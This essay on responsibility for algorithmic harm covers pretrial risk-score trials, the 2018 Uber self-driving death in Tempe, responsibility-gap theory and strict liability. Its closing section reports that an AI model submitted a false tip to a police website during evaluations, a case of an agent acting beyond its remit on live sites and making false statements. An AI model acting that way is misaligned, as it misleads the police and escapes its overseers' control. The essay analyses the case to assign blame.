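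Seeing the scores made no significant difference to how often judges made mistakes. Judges agreed with the PSA in about 75% of cases when they saw it, compared with 70% when they didn't. But they imposed cash bail about as often, in 25.6% of cases with the score and 25.2% without. Following the PSA automatically would have been harsher, since it recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. It would also have led to more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white defendants. This is evidence against assuming that a tool must be fairer than a judge because it leaves out race.

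These interim data covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. The same judge also decided cases with and without scores, and may have carried habits from one kind of case to the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulated judges to examine how biases in judges' responses could change the estimated effect in Dane County.

The latest results come from a similar trial in Utah, where Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases. Without the score, judges released about 18% of defendants without cash bail, although the PSA recommended this for about 66%. With the score, they released about 24% this way. The PSA's recommendations were more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah but harsher elsewhere, so a court cannot assume that another court's results will apply to it.

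According to Imai and colleagues, whether the PSA scores improved decisions depends on how harmful one considers cash bail compared with new crimes and missed court dates. In general, the more harmful one thinks cash bail is, the better the decisions made with the PSA look.

They also criticize risk scores for estimating only what would happen if a defendant were released. Two defendants might get the same high score because both are likely to reoffend after release, even though bail might prevent only one of them from doing so. For some low-risk defendants, bail might even cause a crime.

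A wider review, *Man and machine* (2026), finds that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. It points out that an accurate tool can have little effect if judges routinely disregard it. The hope in *Moral AI* for less biased and more interpretable AI therefore looks incomplete, because a better score still has to change what judges do.

### The case for abolishing the tools

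Many civil-rights groups want courts to stop using these tools. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement with 119 signatories including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, calls for ending secured money bail and jailing far fewer people before trial, without using risk scores. It argues that the tools repeat the bias in police and court records while making the result look impartial. It also argues that no algorithm can determine how much risk justifies detention, because that is a political judgment. A label such as "high risk" makes that judgment look like a measurement.

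The reply that judges are biased too does not fully answer this objection, because the signatories also want to change how judges now work. They propose a presumption of release, with detention only after a prompt hearing at which the defendant has a lawyer and the prosecution proves a specific danger or risk of flight by clear and convincing evidence. A defender of the tools can reasonably answer that someone at that hearing still has to make a prediction, and may do it worse without statistics. But such predictions would be made about far fewer defendants, and each would have a chance to respond.

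The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights says that where the tools remain in use, they should never recommend detention, and courts should withdraw any tool that does not measurably reduce it. Judged by cash bail, which is only a rough guide to detention because some people pay and go home, the PSA had almost no effect in Dane County and did somewhat better in Utah. Neither trial included the kind of hearing the signatories want, so they can't show whether courts would do better with such hearings and no scores.

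## Responsibility for harm and the Uber death in Arizona

When a judge jails a harmless defendant partly because of a risk score, the judge, the tool's maker and the court that bought it can each blame the others. The responsibility chapter of *Moral AI* discusses who should answer for such harm. According to Szczęch, *Moral AI* treats responsibility as being subject to sanctions, which can be moral (ostracism, shame, guilt) or legal (fines, prison). Asking who is responsible for a harm therefore means asking who should face these sanctions.

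Who deserves to be sanctioned for a harm is a different question from what caused it. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail may kill someone without deserving punishment, while a mechanic who skipped an inspection may deserve it without being at the scene. Moral and legal sanctions can also differ. People may condemn legal conduct, and a court may order a company to pay for damage that reasonable care would not have prevented.

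### The crash in Tempe

The chapter's central case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph. Uber was testing its self-driving system in the car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

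The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but the software kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
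|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

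Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and treated unknown objects as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

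At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Two design choices then delayed the braking. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer do so, and with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

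A rough calculation shows how much these choices may have affected the speed of the impact. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) 1.2 seconds before impact, and was about 22 metres away. If it had braked then at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (18 mph). The real figure would have been higher, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber limited how abruptly the system could apply them.

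The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's setup switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

Video shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact and looked up about a second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

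Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was a felony, but a court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone, and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat.

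### Vasquez and the "moral crumple zone"

*Moral AI* considers six candidates for responsibility: Vasquez, Herzberg, the system's designers, Uber, the Arizona government and the AI. (The book's own list, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability* quotes, also separates Uber's safety managers from its engineers.)

The case against Vasquez is that she had one main task and was not doing it. In her favour, the authors say that events moved so quickly that she might have been unable to react in time anyway. The NTSB's evidence weakens this defence, because its investigators found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

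A better defence starts from why she looked away. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand amid confusing alarms. They made fatal mistakes, which American headlines focused on. Fewer readers learned that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. Similarly, within days of Herzberg's death, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges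 against the safety driver.

Research on automation supports part of this defence. People are very poor at watching for rare failures, and the more reliable a system is, the less closely they watch it. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had also made her task harder by removing the second employee from each car about five months before the crash. The human-factors writer Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that nobody could watch the same monotonous road attentively for that many circuits, and that prosecutors should not have charged her.

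Green's argument is a better excuse for a driver whose mind wanders than for one who watches a television show. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and enough time to use them, and Uber's rules banned phones. So she had more control than Elish's definition suggests, and she deserves some blame even if she was only reading work messages. But Uber knew that its drivers were breaking this rule. It caught 18 of them using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem. The crumple zone therefore explains why Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, but it does not show that she was innocent.

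### Herzberg, the designers, Uber and Arizona

*Moral AI* notes that Herzberg wore dark clothes, had taken drugs and crossed where pedestrians were not allowed to. Green goes further, arguing that her behaviour was probably the major cause of her death, since she could have waited for a gap in the traffic and a car's headlights are easy to see. Even if Green is right about the cause, that does little to settle who was responsible. Nobody can fine or imprison Herzberg, so in practice, holding her responsible would reduce what her family receives or excuse someone else. Arizona law required her to give way to traffic, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian. Her mistake was also a common one, and the strip between the carriageways had brick paving that looked like a path, although signs there told people to use the crosswalk.

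The designers failed to allow for jaywalkers, and made several other errors. Their best excuse is that everyone expects an experimental system to fail, which is why a human sat in the car. But they could have foreseen this particular failure. Uber trained its safety drivers with dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and the drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, says that a person confused by something in the road would slow down, whereas the car carried on. How much blame any one engineer deserves depends on who chose and approved these features.

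Moral AI argues that Uber itself had low safety standards and ignored earlier problems. The NTSB's findings support the complaint about standards. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager, and it rarely reviewed what its drivers were doing. In its favour, it gave them at least three weeks of training and dismissed nine of the 18 it caught with phones. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and rewrote the software. In a simulation, the September 2018 version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The fault was easier to find in hindsight, but Uber apparently corrected it within six months.

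The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's inattention as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Green objects that safety agencies tend to name whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident as its probable cause. That is a reasonable way to describe a sequence of events but a poor way to apportion blame, because others may have made the accident likely months earlier.

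Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission, and by late 2019 it still had no approval process. According to Szczęch, *Moral AI* points out that California had already stopped Uber's tests there. The federal government also had no safety standards for such systems, which was a reason for Arizona to be more cautious. State officials could cite this gap in their defense and add that they neither built nor ran the car. Voters can punish officials for lax oversight more easily than courts can.

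### Blaming the AI

*Moral AI* says that AI is not currently subject to legal sanctions, but that moral sanctions might apply to it to some degree. It is hard to see how moral sanctions could have applied to Uber's software. Its developers could correct or delete it, but it could not feel shame or understand a reproach.

People still seem willing to blame AI. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two surveys of 200 people each, using real defendants' records from the COMPAS risk tool. Participants judged bail decisions in which a human or an AI either advised the judge or made the decision. They assigned similar levels of blame, liability and causal responsibility to AI and humans, but were more inclined to assign humans forward-looking responsibilities, such as a duty to protect a defendant's rights. They expected both humans and AI to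 justify their decisions.

The same researchers' *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reported three further studies with 1,153 participants. People blamed an AI system, its designers and its users just as much whether or not the system could explain itself. They blamed the designers and users more when they thought an outcome was unfair or harmful, but this had little effect on how they judged the AI. How much they blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense.

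These surveys describe how people react, and a majority can blame something that is not a proper target of blame. Participants in the 2021 surveys held AI liable for compensation about as readily as they held humans liable, although an AI has no money to pay it. Both papers predate the widespread use of AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so opinions may have changed.

### Gap or shared responsibility?

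A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm for which it seems no one can properly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. He argued from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control and foresee. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act on rules that nobody wrote or could predict. Its makers and users then lack the control that responsibility requires, and the machine can't be responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.

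Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered a case in which such a weapon deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict its choice, or the commander, who did not control it. He also argued that punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

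Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that responsibility covers several practices, including demanding reasons, criticizing character and imposing sanctions. People have long adapted these practices to unusual cases. If one does not suit a machine or its maker, another may.

The Tempe crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Machine learning helps to explain why the car could not classify a woman pushing a bicycle, but people chose to have the software discard her tracking history and delay braking, to switch off Volvo's system, and to remove the second employee. They could foresee the danger in each choice. Responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each one did. Vasquez's guilt does not make Uber any less guilty, because blame is not a fixed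 quantity to be divided between them.

A real responsibility gap would require a harm that occurred even though everyone had been careful. An example might be a thoroughly tested car that is safer than human drivers but kills a cyclist because of a learned quirk that no reasonable test would have found. If releasing the car was reasonable because it saved lives overall, blame seems out of place, though a critic of Matthias could say that the company knowingly released something unpredictable and must answer for the result. Similarly, when a well-tested drug has a rare and fatal side effect, people usually call the death a misfortune and ask who will look after the family.

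### What strict liability could settle

According to *Moral AI*, leaving responsibility unsettled weakens incentives for safety, makes it harder to compensate victims and shifts blame onto the AI. The law could reduce some of these problems even without a verdict on Herzberg's death.

Strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, addresses compensation most directly. A victim's family would not have to show which engineer was careless, and the company would have to pay even if an unforeseeable quirk caused the harm. Herzberg's family received a settlement quickly without such a rule, but a family with a less publicized case might not.

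Strict liability also improves incentives. Suppose that a $1 million safety feature would remove a 10% chance of a death for which the company would owe $20 million. Under strict liability, the feature saves the company an expected $2 million, so it is worth buying. If victims had to prove fault and could do so in only a quarter of such cases, the expected saving would fall to $500,000, and a company that cared only about money would leave the feature out. The incentive still depends on the size of the payments, and a rich company may treat them as a running cost.

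The rule would leave blame unsettled because it is designed to apply regardless of fault. Careful and reckless companies would both have to pay, so a payment would not show that a company had done wrong. The company could pay in full and still tell the public that the AI or the safety driver was at fault.

Product liability law usually requires the victim to prove that the product was defective, which is difficult when the software is opaque. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive addresses this. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If a company withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The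 directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so its effect on AI cases is still unknown.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a US federal jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a distracted driver and Tesla. In 2019 the driver reached for a dropped phone in Florida while his Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

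The punitive damages matter for the definition of responsibility in *Moral AI* because they are meant to punish, whereas compensation repairs a loss. By awarding them, the jury treated Tesla as responsible in the full sense. Unlike in Tempe, the distracted driver did not receive all the official blame.

### A false tip to the police

The six-candidate list can also be applied to a more recent case, although Moral AI does not do this itself. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, so it did far less harm than the crash in Tempe. Anthropic disclosed the incident along with other unintended actions that its models had taken on real websites during evaluations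 and internal use.

Some of the candidates for responsibility have clear counterparts here. The designers are the people who trained the model and those who gave it access to the live internet. The company is Anthropic, which took two months to notice and report the incident and later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The government's responsibility is harder to assess, because it depends on what rules one thinks officials should already have made for testing AI agents on public websites. The police are in Herzberg's position, but they were hardly careless, since they only accepted tips from the public.

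Vasquez has no obvious counterpart here. If nobody was watching the model as it worked, no nearby human could serve as a crumple zone, and the blame could fall on either the company or the AI. It is more tempting to blame the AI here than it was to blame Uber's software, because the AI wrote a false statement in plain English and a headline saying that Claude sent the tip is accurate. But the police's complaint about the delay can only be about people, because it was Anthropic's job to check what its model had done.
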